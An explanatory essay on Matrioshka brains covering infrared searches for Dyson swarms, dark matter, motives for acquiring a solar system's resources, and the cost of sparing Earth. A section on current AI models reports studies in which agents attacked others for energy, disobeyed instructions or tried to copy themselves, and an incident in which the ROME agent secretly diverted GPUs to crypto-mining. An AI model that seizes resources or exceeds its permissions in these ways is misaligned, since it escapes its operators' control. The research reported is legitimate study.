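Only the outermost shell of a complete set of nested shells is visible from outside, so astronomers using an infrared telescope could not tell a Matrioshka brain from an ordinary Dyson swarm at the same temperature. The temperature determines the wavelength at which the object shines most brightly: about 3 microns at 1,000 kelvin, 10 microns at 300, 100 microns at 30 and 300 microns at 10.

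An unfinished swarm would look like a normal star with too much infrared. If a swarm at 180 kelvin caught a tenth of the light from a star at 3,500 kelvin, the star would look 10 percent dimmer in visible light, which is easy to miss. But the swarm would be about eight times as bright as the star at 12 microns, and about ninety times as bright at 22 microns, so most searches have looked for extra heat rather than missing light.

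Dust also turns starlight into infrared, so it can be mistaken for a swarm. It surrounds young stars, old red giants, and stars whose planets have recently collided. Dyson anticipated this problem in a 1966 passage that Wright quotes, where he asked that nobody call an object artificial unless it looked abnormal in at least two independent kinds of observation.

Thorough searches became possible with IRAS, a satellite launched in 1983 that made the first mid-infrared survey of the sky. Wright's review lists the main results. Jugaku and Nishimura examined 384 nearby stars similar to the Sun and found no good candidates. Richard Carrigan used the satellite's spectra to look at sources across the whole sky. In 2009 he found four good candidates but concluded that all four were probably distant red giants.

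### Whole galaxies

A civilisation that could enclose one star could probably reach others, so some astronomers have looked for galaxies in which most of the stars are enclosed. The largest such search covered about 100,000 galaxies and used WISE, a NASA satellite launched in 2009 that mapped the sky at four wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 microns. According to Lacki, the search ruled out any galaxies in the sample that turned 85 percent of their starlight into mid-infrared heat, and set weaker limits on those that captured half or a quarter.

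This is weaker evidence against Matrioshka brains than it seems, because most of a galaxy's light comes from a small number of very bright stars. By Lacki's rough figures for our part of the galaxy, stars brighter than the Sun produce about 97 percent of the light. A civilisation could build a brain around every other star, which is the great majority of them, and capture only about 3 percent of the light, too little for the WISE survey to detect.

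Lacki searched for something much colder. He imagined a galaxy filled with artificial dust, each grain a microscopic antenna and perhaps a computer, until the whole galaxy was opaque. The dust would have so much surface area that it would radiate at a temperature no more than about a kelvin above the microwave background. The Planck satellite, which mapped that background, should have recorded such a galaxy as a bright microwave source, but none of the sources in its 100-gigahertz catalogue had the right spectrum. That rules out shrouded galaxies like ours out to more than two billion light-years, a volume containing about three million galaxies.

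Lacki concluded that civilisations running whole galaxies are so rare that they "basically do not exist" in the observable universe. This conclusion is reasonable for the two kinds of galaxy these surveys could detect, but it doesn't apply to a few Matrioshka brains scattered through an otherwise normal galaxy.

### Seven candidates from Project Hephaistos

The most detailed search of individual stars is Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University. In 2024 its team published a search of about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. They combined visible-light data from the Gaia satellite, near-infrared data from the 2MASS survey and longer-wavelength data from WISE to look for stars whose brightness at 12 and 22 microns matched a model of a partial swarm. Seven stars passed every test, and all were M dwarfs, the small red stars that are the most common kind.

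The team then looked for a second abnormality and found none. For the third *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) took spectra of two of the seven candidates and of three similar stars that had narrowly missed selection. All ten stars had ordinary masses, sizes and compositions for M dwarfs. The spectra showed no sign of youth, which made leftover dust from planet formation unlikely, so the heat was hard to explain if it came from the stars.

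The extra infrared light from the seven candidates probably comes from distant galaxies behind the stars. WISE blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds at 12 microns and 12 arcseconds at 22 microns, so a galaxy almost directly behind a star looks like part of it. Some galaxies contain a giant black hole wrapped in hot dust, which makes them bright at these two wavelengths and faint at shorter ones. Such galaxies are rare, but one lying behind only one star in 700,000 would produce seven candidates among five million stars. The astronomer Andrew Blain estimated in 2024 that there are enough of these galaxies to account for all seven by chance.

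Radio telescopes provided the first direct evidence of background contamination. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. The candidates are M dwarfs, which seldom produce steady radio emission that such surveys can detect. The same three astronomers then observed G in much finer detail. In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025), they identified the radio source as the active core of a background galaxy and detected no radio emission from the star.

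The James Webb Space Telescope observed D and E in the summer of 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper that its images, which are sharp enough to separate objects an arcsecond apart, show a galaxy about that far from each star. The star is brighter at 5.6 microns, but the galaxy is brighter at 10 and 15 microns. A swarm would have been too close to its star to show up as a separate object. At 22 microns, WISE recorded about three times as much light from E as Webb did. The team doesn't know why, but their measurement may have missed some of the galaxy's outer light.

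*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the infrared light from the other candidates is centred on the star. For B, the 12-micron light is centred 2.8 arcseconds from the star and half an arcsecond from the radio source. For C, it is centred 3.7 arcseconds from the star and 0.4 arcseconds from a faint object that is probably a galaxy.

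The table gives the temperature and share of starlight that a swarm would need to explain each star's infrared, and the state of the evidence in 2026.

| Candidate | Temperature | Share of starlight | Evidence for a background source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 8% | suggestive: radio source 1.3 arcseconds away |
| B | 275 K | 7% | strong: infrared matches radio source |
| C | 187 K | 14% | strong: infrared matches faint galaxy |
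| D | 178 K | 16% | confirmed by Webb |
| E | 180 K | 8% | confirmed by Webb |
| F | 176 K | 17% | marginal |
| G | 100 K | 13% | confirmed by radio imaging |
| H | 130 K | 10% | marginal |
| I | 99 K | 15% | none found in archives |
| J | 114 K | 6% | marginal |

Candidate A is the strangest because its light is about 1.5 arcseconds off centre even at the two shortest WISE wavelengths, far more than for comparable M dwarfs. At A's distance, that is more than 200 AU. A swarm should be centred on its star, so the offset is better evidence for something in the background, though Ren and colleagues leave open the possibility of a technological signal.

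The archives also showed nothing obviously wrong with candidate D before Webb found its galaxy, so the lack of problems in candidate I's archival data is weak evidence that it is different. No candidate has survived high-resolution examination.

### What could still be hidden

Project Hephaistos could miss a finished Matrioshka brain because it started from stars that Gaia can see in visible light, and a complete shell would block that light. The brain would appear as an infrared source with no visible star, so a search like Carrigan's, which started from infrared sources, is a better test. Even for partial swarms, the first Hephaistos paper, in 2022, set only weak limits unless the swarm covered nearly all of the star, because young dusty stars look similar.

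Temperature matters even more. At 63 kelvin, about the temperature of Bradbury's nitrogen-cooled shell, a swarm that caught half the light of a Sun-like star would be more than 200 times as bright as the star at 22 microns, and WISE could easily detect it if it were close enough. At 30 kelvin, the swarm would add only about 6 percent to the star's brightness at that wavelength. Searches that rely on WISE would therefore miss brains colder than some temperature between those two.

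A very cold Matrioshka brain would still emit detectable heat, because it has to radiate all the power it uses. A complete 30-kelvin shell around a star like the Sun would be bright enough at 100 microns for IRAS to detect from more than a thousand light-years away. But natural dust in galaxies is typically at about 20 kelvin, so the sky at those wavelengths is full of clouds and distant galaxies with similar colours. An existing catalogue could already include a very cold brain misidentified as one of these.

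Hiding this way would take a great deal of material. A 30-kelvin shell needs almost twenty times the area of the 63-kelvin one, and the 63-kelvin shell's radiators would already outweigh the planets. The small, hot designs that Wright recommends are the easiest to find.

### Dark matter and missing stars

Bradbury suspected that astronomers had already found Matrioshka brains without recognising them. Galaxies rotate as if they contained far more mass than anyone can see, and he told the Extropians in July 1999 that this *dark matter* had got him thinking about the subject. Young brains would be warm, perhaps 50 to 1,000 kelvin, but old ones would be cold and very hard to see. When a report in January 2000 put the mass of a galaxy's dark halo at five trillion Suns or more, he suggested that the explanation was either many Matrioshka brains or "a really really strange universe with magic matter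 in it".

The idea was less eccentric then than it sounds now, because astronomers were seriously considering dim objects made of ordinary matter, such as brown dwarfs and dead stars. One survey seemed to have detected a large population of them as they passed in front of more distant stars. Others on the list had doubts. When astronomers reported enough hydrogen gas in one galaxy to account for its missing mass, Sandberg asked Bradbury whether this counted against his theory or just showed that the brains were "sloppy eaters".

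Another list member made a better objection, which was that Matrioshka brains would give off infrared. Very energetic gamma rays are destroyed when they collide with infrared light, yet some reach us from distant galaxies, so space can't contain too much infrared. The reply was that this limit applies only to fairly warm radiation, and that the brains could be colder than liquid nitrogen. It cited Marvin Minsky, the artificial intelligence pioneer, who had told Dyson at an early conference that advanced computers should run only slightly above the background temperature.

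A brain's low temperature changes the wavelength of the heat it radiates but not the amount of energy. If a halo of five trillion solar masses were made of Sun-like stars inside brains, it would radiate nearly eighty times as much power as the whole Milky Way. Red dwarfs with a fifth of the Sun's mass would still produce about twice the Milky Way's output. That much heat around every large galaxy would be very hard to miss in infrared and microwave maps of the sky.

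Evidence from the early universe rules out Matrioshka brains as the dark matter, because they would be made of ordinary matter and need stars for power. The pattern in the microwave background dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, long before the first stars, and it already shows about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. The amounts of hydrogen, helium and deuterium left over from the first few minutes independently give the same low figure for ordinary matter. Later surveys also found far fewer dim objects in the halo than early results had suggested. That leaves Bradbury's other explanation, "magic matter", although nobody yet knows what it is.

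Bradbury also thought that stars astronomers expected to find but didn't might be inside Matrioshka brains. A galaxy with many enclosed stars would look too faint for its mass. James Annis checked more than 100 galaxies for this in 1999. In 2015, Zackrisson and colleagues looked for faint galaxies, then looked for their missing light in the infrared. According to Wright, neither search found a good candidate.

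By 2006 Bradbury's position seems to have shifted. He and Ćirković, in their paper, treat dark matter as exotic particles that a civilisation might use. They also take Annis's result as strong support for the view that engineering on scales much larger than a planetary system is difficult and resource-intensive for every civilisation.

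## Why a mind would want a whole solar system

Bradbury explained how a civilisation could turn nearly all of a star's light into computing, but he mostly assumed that it would want to. Other writers have suggested three motives. The *convergence argument* is that more matter and energy would help with almost any goal. The *competition argument* is that whoever takes the most will end up with nearly everything, even if most minds want very little. The *moral argument* is that starlight could support lives worth living, so leaving it unused is a loss.

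An objection to one of these arguments may not affect the others. A mind content with a small computer and a virtual garden is a counterexample to the convergence argument. It is consistent with the competition argument, whose conclusion is only that a greedier neighbour will end up with the sunlight. It is also consistent with the moral argument, under which the contented mind would be neglecting a duty.

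### More resources for almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the convergence argument its modern form. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something counteracts them. One of these is a drive to acquire resources.

Omohundro's later example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot has a reason to break into computers for processing power and to rob banks for money to buy chess books and tutors. Omohundro (2013) extended the same reasoning beyond the Earth in *Rational agents have universal drives*. A system that gets resources sooner can use them for longer and keep others from having them. Since "most resources are ultimately in space", a system has a reason to get there before others do.

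The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His *instrumental convergence* thesis holds that some intermediate goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. If both are true, a very intelligent mind is not especially likely to have modest goals, and even goals that look harmless could lead it to seek vast resources.

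Four premises carry the argument from here to a whole solar system:

- The mind pursues its goal by choosing whatever has the best expected result.
- Extra resources would improve that result, if only slightly.
- Nothing in the goal counts against taking them.
- Taking them costs less than they bring in.

Bostrom considered an objection to the second premise. People acquire far more than they need largely for status, so a mind with nobody to impress might stop once it had enough computing power to run itself. He replied that such a mind could use more power to think faster and for longer, create other lives, or build backups and defences. These projects "could easily consume far more than one planet's worth of resources". Even a mind that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to work out better ways of arranging the planet and to guard it.

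His most extreme case is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there were 32 and that each met the specification, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if the agent has nothing better to do and loses nothing by checking, it never has a reason to stop.

The paperclip case depends heavily on that second condition. Expansion might attract a rival or produce a fault that destroys the paperclips, and after enough checks this risk would outweigh the tiny remaining doubt. The case also assumes an agent that always seeks the highest expected score. In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon proposed agents that *satisfice*, or carry out any plan that passes a set threshold. A satisficer with 32 paperclips could stop, but it could also build a powerful maximiser to do the job, since that plan passes the threshold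 too.

### A small universe of bits

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states the argument mathematically. It models a universe divided into regions. An agent acts in each region, and its actions can use up or produce resources. The agent's score is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states, and it picks the sequence of actions that leads to the highest score.

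The central idea of "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" is a *cheap lunch*, a series of actions, such as building solar panels, that needs some resources to start but returns them and yields new ones. Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it achieve more elsewhere than it could without outside resources. The paper proves that every optimal strategy then takes resources from that region. The result still holds if the agent cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the agent could lose by changing the region.

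They illustrate this with a toy model, the Bit Universe, in which every region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 for one unit of energy, which leaves a permanent X, or use one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it can value them more in some regions than in others.

In a small case with two regions, the home region starts as 0000, and each 1 there is worth one point. The far region starts as 1010. If the agent leaves the far region alone, it can score at most two points at home, by burning two bits and flipping the other two. If it can also use the far region, the result depends on how much it values each 1 there.

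| Value of each far 1 | Best final state at home | Best final state of the far region | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | four 1s | XXXX | 4 |
| 0.4 | four 1s | XXXX | 4 |
| 0.6 | three 1s, one X | 1X1X | 4.2 |
| 2 | one 1, three Xs | 1111 | 9 |

The agent changes the far region at all four values. At 0 or 0.4, it strips the region bare. At 0.6, it spares the 1s but burns the 0s. At 2, it sacrifices most of its home to fill the far region with 1s. The theorem covers the values 0 and 0.4, because the agent gains two points at home, while the far region's four bits could change the score by at most 1.6 points even at 0.4.

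Under Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to mine Mercury for solar collectors, energy would be a very small obstacle for a mind that could build them. By their figures, each square metre of collector needs about 8 kilograms of mined material, which takes some 700 megajoules to refine and launch. The finished collector gathers that much energy in less than three days.

The mathematics adds more precision than evidence to the argument. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call their theorems "not mathematically difficult" and note that the agent is in effect all-knowing and is not part of the world it acts on. The model also has no penalty for delay, because only the final state counts. An agent that wanted its 1s quickly, or disliked burning things, might behave differently.

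### Whether taking more is worth the trouble

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, he observes, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. An agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology or hoard resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

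Gallow then asked what a superintelligent agent would probably do if nobody knew its desires. He modelled this by giving every possible history of the world a random value, with no history favoured in advance and each value independent of the others. For any two plans, the agent is then as likely to prefer the first as the second. He still found that the agent tends to favour plans with more predictable results, to avoid changing its own desires, and to keep more choices open for later, but he found no general bias towards acquiring resources.

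His result about pairs of plans is correct, but it is weaker evidence against convergence than it seems, because two particular plans can be evenly matched even when nearly all the best plans begin with the same step. For example, building a solar collector first might let a mind bring about any of 100 outcomes, while acting at once would limit it to 10 others. If the mind's values are random, each of the 110 outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so there is a 91 percent chance that the best one requires the collector.

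Gallow's bias towards keeping choices open covers this example, so the disagreement is mainly about whether resources bring more choices, which they usually do in ordinary physical projects. But a large project may also have less predictable results, which counts against it in his model, and he gives no way to tell which bias would be stronger in a realistic case. The model also doesn't account for the fact that similar worlds usually satisfy a desire to similar degrees. A mind that likes a world with a million proofs will probably like one with two million, which makes extra computing power more reliably useful than it would be if the mind's values were random.

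Other philosophers have asked how much the thesis can predict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in it, but says that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without knowing something about its goals. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences, including formal theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, don't support a version strong enough to show that power-seeking AI threatens humanity's existence. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The paperclip agent shows why this account is needed, since a billionth check would barely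 promote its goal.

A mind capable of dismantling planets is much closer to Tarsney's exception than to Gallow's milk courier, so the convergence argument is stronger for Matrioshka brains than for present-day machines. But it still depends on the cost of expansion. Bostrom expected the cost of extra resources to fall drastically once self-copying probes existed. Gallow replies that a cost is simply something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can know that costs will be low without knowing the agent's desires. He is right that a mind might dislike expansion for its own sake. But the energy and material used to build a collector are costs for any mind that has another use for them, and whether the collector recoups them can be calculated from physics.

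Impatience is a more specific obstacle. Bostrom argued that a mind that discounts the future would still keep expanding, because it would discount the cost of a later probe as much as the benefit. That argument works for choosing when to start, but not if the benefit arrives long after the cost. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, a benefit that arrives after the 31 years needed to dismantle Mercury is worth about a fifth of an immediate one. Dismantling Jupiter takes at least 170 years even with the Sun's full output, and a benefit that far off is worth 1/4,000 of an immediate one. A mind with this discount rate could sensibly dismantle Mercury and leave Jupiter alone.

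Adding mass also brings diminishing returns, because computing near the Landauer limit grows only as the fourth root of the mass. The giant planets contain about 225 times as much matter as the rocky ones. Even if every kilogram could become radiator, which hydrogen and helium can't, adding them would only multiply the computing by about four. A patient mind that always wanted more computing would still want that. But Omohundro expected a rational system to divide its resources so that a little more would do equal good in every use. A builder following that rule would stop enlarging the cold shells once the effort could achieve more elsewhere. The convergence argument therefore explains a swarm that captures the Sun's light much better than it explains the demolition of every planet.

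### What current AI models do with resources

Researchers have begun to look for this kind of behaviour in language models. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami placed language-model agents in a simple simulated world. Each agent used energy and died when it ran out. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack others, and the researchers did not program them to survive. When energy was plentiful, agents shared it and reproduced. When it was extremely scarce, the strongest models attacked other agents for it at rates above 80 percent. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a zone of lethal poison, and the share that obeyed fell from 100 to 33 percent.

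The experiment can't easily show whether the models attacked because they reasoned about means and ends, as convergence predicts, or because they imitated the human writing they learned from, in which characters in survival stories fight over food. The models' sharing is at least as relevant to a Matrioshka brain, because resources are plentiful for a mind surrounded by unused starlight.

Yufei He and colleagues tested instrumental goals more directly in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025). They wrote tasks and compared models trained to reach objectives with models trained mainly on human ratings of their answers. In some cases, a model whose task was to make money tried to copy itself. This fits the thesis, since a second copy could earn more, but test tasks can also prompt the behaviour they are meant to detect.

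A less artificial case appears in a technical report on the ROME agent, published at the turn of 2026 by a team connected with the Chinese company Alibaba. While the agent was learning to carry out tasks with software tools, security systems flagged unusual traffic from the training servers. The team found that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its instructions or necessary for its tasks. The episode is a real case of an AI system taking computing power without permission, but an odd example of convergence, because the mining didn't clearly serve the agent's assigned goal.

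These results provide very little evidence about whether a mind would want whole planets. A data centre that draws a gigawatt uses less than a hundred-million-billionth of the Sun's output. More importantly, none of the experiments tested whether an agent that had finished its task would keep acquiring resources when doing so took almost no effort, and Bostrom's claim about unlimited acquisition depends on that case.

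### Competition without greed

The competition argument doesn't depend on what most minds want. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) worked it out for colonists spreading between stars, which he called "oases" in a mostly empty space. He assumed that colonists have varied or changeable values, that each colony is free to act on its own, and that unclaimed oases go to whoever arrives first, because property rights would be very hard to enforce against ships travelling near the speed of light. If expansion continues for long enough, the colonists at the frontier will be those whose habits keep them there.

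His model describes a colony that grows at an oasis and then launches "seeds" towards others. Let *N* be the number of seeds it launches and *A* the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony then produces N/A new colonies on average. If *x* is the distance between one generation and the next and *T* the time, the frontier moves at the highest speed x/T for which

$$\frac{N}{A} \geq 1$$

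Suppose a colony launches a million seeds and one in a thousand survives to found a new colony. Some of the thousand new colonies could launch sooner with fewer seeds, or send faster seeds and lose more of them, and still multiply while pulling ahead of the rest. Others could then outrun them in the same way, until on average only one seed from each colony survives. Colonists at the frontier end up devoting nearly all their resources to speed, whatever their ancestors wanted.

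This result is less favourable to Matrioshka brains than people who cite the competition argument might expect. Hanson concluded that few colonists would stay behind the frontier, and that those who did would be in too much of a hurry for slow extraction projects that might leave large visible structures. His model allows for wide regions of space with "large amounts of unused resources". It does leave room for a brief building phase at home, because in two cases he showed that colonists should wait to launch until their local growth slows. A swarm that doubled every eight months would keep growing quickly until it had captured most of the Sun's light, so leaving would make sense only after that.

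The pressure to use up every resource also depends on short hops between stars, which allow many generations of selection. *Space races*, a later analysis of the same problem, notes that long-range colonisation would involve few generations and limited resources, so internal competition might lead to different strategies. Armstrong and Sandberg allowed six hours of sunlight for their launches. The people at home could then use the remaining several billion years of sunlight however they liked and lose almost nothing in the race.

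Some astronomers expected selection to work in the opposite direction. As Hanson recounts, Papagiannis argued in 1984 that only civilisations that replaced material growth with non-material goals would survive the limits of their own planetary systems. Carl Sagan and William Newman thought that aggressive societies would destroy themselves before colonising much. Both ideas are plausible for some civilisations, but to explain why the galaxy is quiet, they would have to apply to practically every civilisation and every group within it, because a single exception could spread.

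*Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008) makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate "during a crucial era". Coordination is much easier within one planetary system than between stars. Light crosses the solar system in hours, so an authority could notice an illegal collector and respond before it grew much. The competition argument is therefore weakest within a single system, where a Matrioshka brain would be built, unless nobody establishes that authority in time.

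No mind in *Accelerando* wants a whole solar system. Most trade around the Sun eventually takes place in Economics 2.0, a market that an ordinary human mind can't join without becoming something no longer human. Those who refuse to change may be content to leave the planets where they are, but they have little influence in the market and so lose their say in what happens to the planets.

Competition might explain why anyone would build nested shells. By Wright's figures, a single owner would gain nothing from adding an inner shell, but a rival might. In his example with engines at full power, a newcomer who builds a 1,000-kelvin shell inside an existing 300-kelvin one gains 0.32 × 10^47 erasures a second. The owner of the outer shell loses 0.58 × 10^47, because only waste heat now reaches it. Trees in a forest compete for light in much the same way, and put resources into tall trunks that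 none of them would need if they all stayed short.

### The lives starlight could support

The moral argument starts from the starlight already going to waste. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) wrote of suns "illuminating and heating empty rooms" and tried to estimate how many people this energy could support. He took his figure for the computing power available from one star, 10^42 operations per second, from Bradbury's *Matrioshka Brains* manuscript, which he credits in a footnote. Bostrom describes this as the output of a star with a "planet-sized computational structure".

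Drexler's mechanical computers lead to the same figure. Each cubic centimetre would carry out about 10^21 instructions a second, and the Sun could power 4 × 10^21 cubic centimetres, for a total of 4 × 10^42 instructions a second. This total depends on the star's power and hardly at all on the planet's mass. Bradbury's figure is a thousand times the one in *Accelerando* and a hundredth of the maximum that Scharf and Witkowski calculated for a shell at 290 kelvin, so the physics allows it, though no existing technology comes close.

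Bostrom puts the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, at 10^13, which gives 10^55 operations a second in total. He divides this by 10^17, a high estimate for one human brain, to get 10^38 minds running at the same time. Counting a life as about a century, he concludes that each century of delay in colonising the supercluster loses 10^38 lives. He gives this as about 10^29 lives a second, though 10^38 divided by the 3.2 billion seconds in a century is about 3 × 10^28.

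The total is probably several times too high, because most stars are much dimmer than the Sun. Bostrom said the exact numbers don't matter, and an error of that size doesn't affect his argument. He was also more cautious than Ćirković, whose estimate from the rate of entropy increase was at least 10^46 lives a century. That figure depends on a civilisation using all the lost entropy, and Bostrom pointed out that no known mechanism comes close to doing so.

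By Bradbury's figure, the Sun alone would support 10^25 minds at a time, more than a million billion for every person now alive. Whether anyone ought to create them depends on several moral premises. The lives must be worth living. A good life must add as much value in a crowded universe as in an empty one. Lives in the distant future must count for about as much as lives today. Bostrom allows the last two premises to be weakened somewhat. For instance, if variety is part of what matters, each extra person might add less of it, but the total value could still be enormous as long as some other part kept adding up.

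The argument also assumes that uploads can have lives. For readers who doubt this, Bostrom offered a fallback estimate in which ten billion biological people live around each star. The loss is still more than ten trillion lives a second across the supercluster. But ten billion people could live around the Sun without anything close to a Matrioshka brain. The moral case for turning planets into computers therefore depends almost entirely on software being able to have experiences, since counting uploads as lives raises the number of lives per star by a factor of 10^15.

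Although the argument seems to favour speed, Bostrom concluded that someone who wants the most good lives should put safety far ahead of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, and people today could speed up or slow down colonisation by decades at most. If the usable future lasts a billion years, a delay of ten million years wastes 1 percent of it. Raising the chance of reaching that future by one percentage point does as much good as avoiding that delay. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now often use the phrase for the loss if expansion fails, although Bostrom's title referred to the loss from delaying it.

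People who think morality concerns only those who exist now, or will exist anyway, can dismiss the loss of possible lives. Bostrom replied that they might still have reason to care, because some people alive today could live long enough to benefit. He thought it unwise to put the chance below about 1 percent, and even a small chance of billions of years of life could be worth a great deal. Speed matters more on this view, because the technology has to arrive before the people alive today die.

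He admitted that one person may not gain much from astronomical wealth. Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less. Greater mental powers and longer lives might not lose their value so quickly, but nobody knows. The convergence argument faces the same problem, that a mind may already be satisfied. The moral argument avoids it only by counting new people instead of making existing people richer.

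Unlike the other two arguments, the moral one helps predict only the behavior of minds that accept it. The orthogonality thesis implies that a mind could understand every step of the argument and still have no motivation to act on it.

### Waiting for a colder universe

Bostrom treated starlight that escapes today as lost. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković saw spending energy today as the greater waste, and proposed that civilisations might lie dormant until the universe cools. They called this the *aestivation hypothesis*, after the dormancy in which some animals pass hot, dry summers. They offered it as a possible solution to the Fermi paradox, since aliens would exist but be mostly inactive.

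After more than a trillion years, the microwave background will be colder than the faint radiation associated with the accelerating expansion of the universe, which sets a minimum temperature of about 2 × 10^-30 kelvin. At the Landauer limit, a joule used then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits as a joule used now. The argument for waiting applies to civilisations that mainly want to compute as much as possible, don't mind when they do it, and can protect their supplies in the meantime.

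Bennett, Hanson and Riedel objected that the argument rests on an unstated assumption that a computer can dispose of its entropy only by sending it to the cosmic background. A tank of gas can also absorb entropy. If the gas expands to twice its volume at a steady temperature, each molecule takes up enough heat from its surroundings to supply the energy for erasing one bit, and erasing the bit returns that heat. The expansion can therefore power as many erasures as the tank has molecules. That number doesn't depend on the temperature, so waiting for a colder universe gains nothing.

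The tank is one of many systems that could absorb a civilisation's unwanted entropy today, and black holes are another. A black hole with the Sun's mass has a temperature of about 6 × 10^-8 kelvin, so in principle a joule of waste heat sent into it could carry away more than forty million times as much entropy as a joule sent into the background. Getting the heat into the black hole would be difficult, but guarding a galaxy for a trillion years would also be difficult.

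The reply removes the fundamental reason to wait, though a civilisation with only a swarm of radiators to dispose of its entropy would still get more computation from each joule in a colder universe. Stars would keep burning their fuel while it lay dormant. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases only 0.7 percent of the mass as energy, so a civilisation able to extract most of the rest could let the stars burn, but one that relied on fusion would have to take them apart before going dormant.

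## What it would cost to leave Earth alone

Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, but it contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets and 0.2 percent of the mass of all eight. A Matrioshka brain that spared Earth would give up almost no energy, but possibly a great deal of building material.

### The price in light

Earth intercepts 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. It presents a disc of area πr² to the Sun, where *r* is its radius. At Earth's distance *d*, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so the fraction that reaches Earth is r²/4d². In a year, Earth receives as much energy as the Sun gives off in 14 milliseconds.

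A shell outside Earth's orbit would lose only the light in Earth's shadow. A swarm closer in would have to leave a large gap, because every part of Earth's day side needs a clear view of the Sun's whole disc. At Mercury's distance the gap would be about 860,000 kilometres across and would let through 1.4 × 10^-5 of the Sun's light, some 30,000 times what Earth catches. Collectors farther out could pick up nearly all the light that missed Earth, so a brain with several shells would lose little more than the light Earth catches. The orbiting units wouldn't need to steer around the gap, because a flat collector could turn edge-on to the Sun for the few hours it took to cross.

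### The price in matter

Builders who only want the Sun's power don't need Earth's matter, since the outer few kilometres of Mercury would supply the collectors. Cold outer shells need far more matter. Near the Landauer limit, computing grows as the fourth root of mass, so a brain built from the rocky planets alone would lose about 16 percent of its computing without Earth. Uranus and Neptune contain more than twenty Earth masses of elements heavier than helium. If the builders could also use those, the loss would fall to about 1 percent.

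Earth is also much harder to quarry than Mercury, because of its stronger gravity and the waste heat from the work. A builder in a hurry would start elsewhere, and Earth might survive for a long time only because the builder had not reached it yet.

A mind that planned to use the Sun's matter would have less reason to want Earth, which has only three millionths of the Sun's mass. In *on eating the sun* (2025), the LessWrong writer jessicata calls the Sun the most "nutritious" thing within reach. It holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and Lloyd's limit on computing speed rises with mass-energy.

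A mind that dismantled the Sun could still light Earth by other means. A perfectly efficient fusion-powered lamp that gave Earth as much light as it now gets from the Sun would burn about 280 kilograms of hydrogen a second, while the Sun burns about 600 million tonnes a second. One reply to *on eating the sun* argued that humanity, if it stayed in power, probably wouldn't dismantle the Sun, because most people would want to go on living on Earth in their physical bodies. The lamp weakens that argument because people could in principle dismantle the Sun and still live on Earth, though they might reasonably refuse to depend on the lamp.

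### Shade and waste heat

A swarm could make Earth uninhabitable without touching it. A swarm of computers inside Earth's orbit would block sunlight, but it would not necessarily freeze the planet, because the computers turn all the power they collect into heat. Once the swarm had reached a steady temperature, Earth would receive the same 1,361 watts per square metre as before, but as infrared. If Earth absorbed all of this, it would radiate at about 278 kelvin, or 5 °C.

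Earth would be dark and chilly, and its plants would die. The wavelengths that photosynthesis can use carry nearly two-fifths of the energy in sunlight, but only about two millionths of the energy in the glow of a 1,000-kelvin shell.

A gap in the swarm would let Earth receive its normal sunlight, but infrared from the nearly half of the swarm in view around the gap would also heat the planet. Earth now radiates to space at an average of 255 kelvin, though the greenhouse effect keeps its surface warmer, at about 288. The added infrared would raise the radiating temperature by 63 degrees, to about 318 kelvin.

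The builders could fix this with a sheet of infrared-reflecting film, placed 1.5 million kilometres from Earth on the side facing the Sun, with an opening in the middle for sunlight. To hide a swarm at Mercury's distance, the film would have to be about 1.3 million kilometres across. If it weighed as much per square metre as Bradbury's collectors, its mass would be about 3 × 10^16 kilograms, a thirty-thousandth of the collectors' mass. The builders would give up more than if they only let Earth have its sunlight, but still very little.

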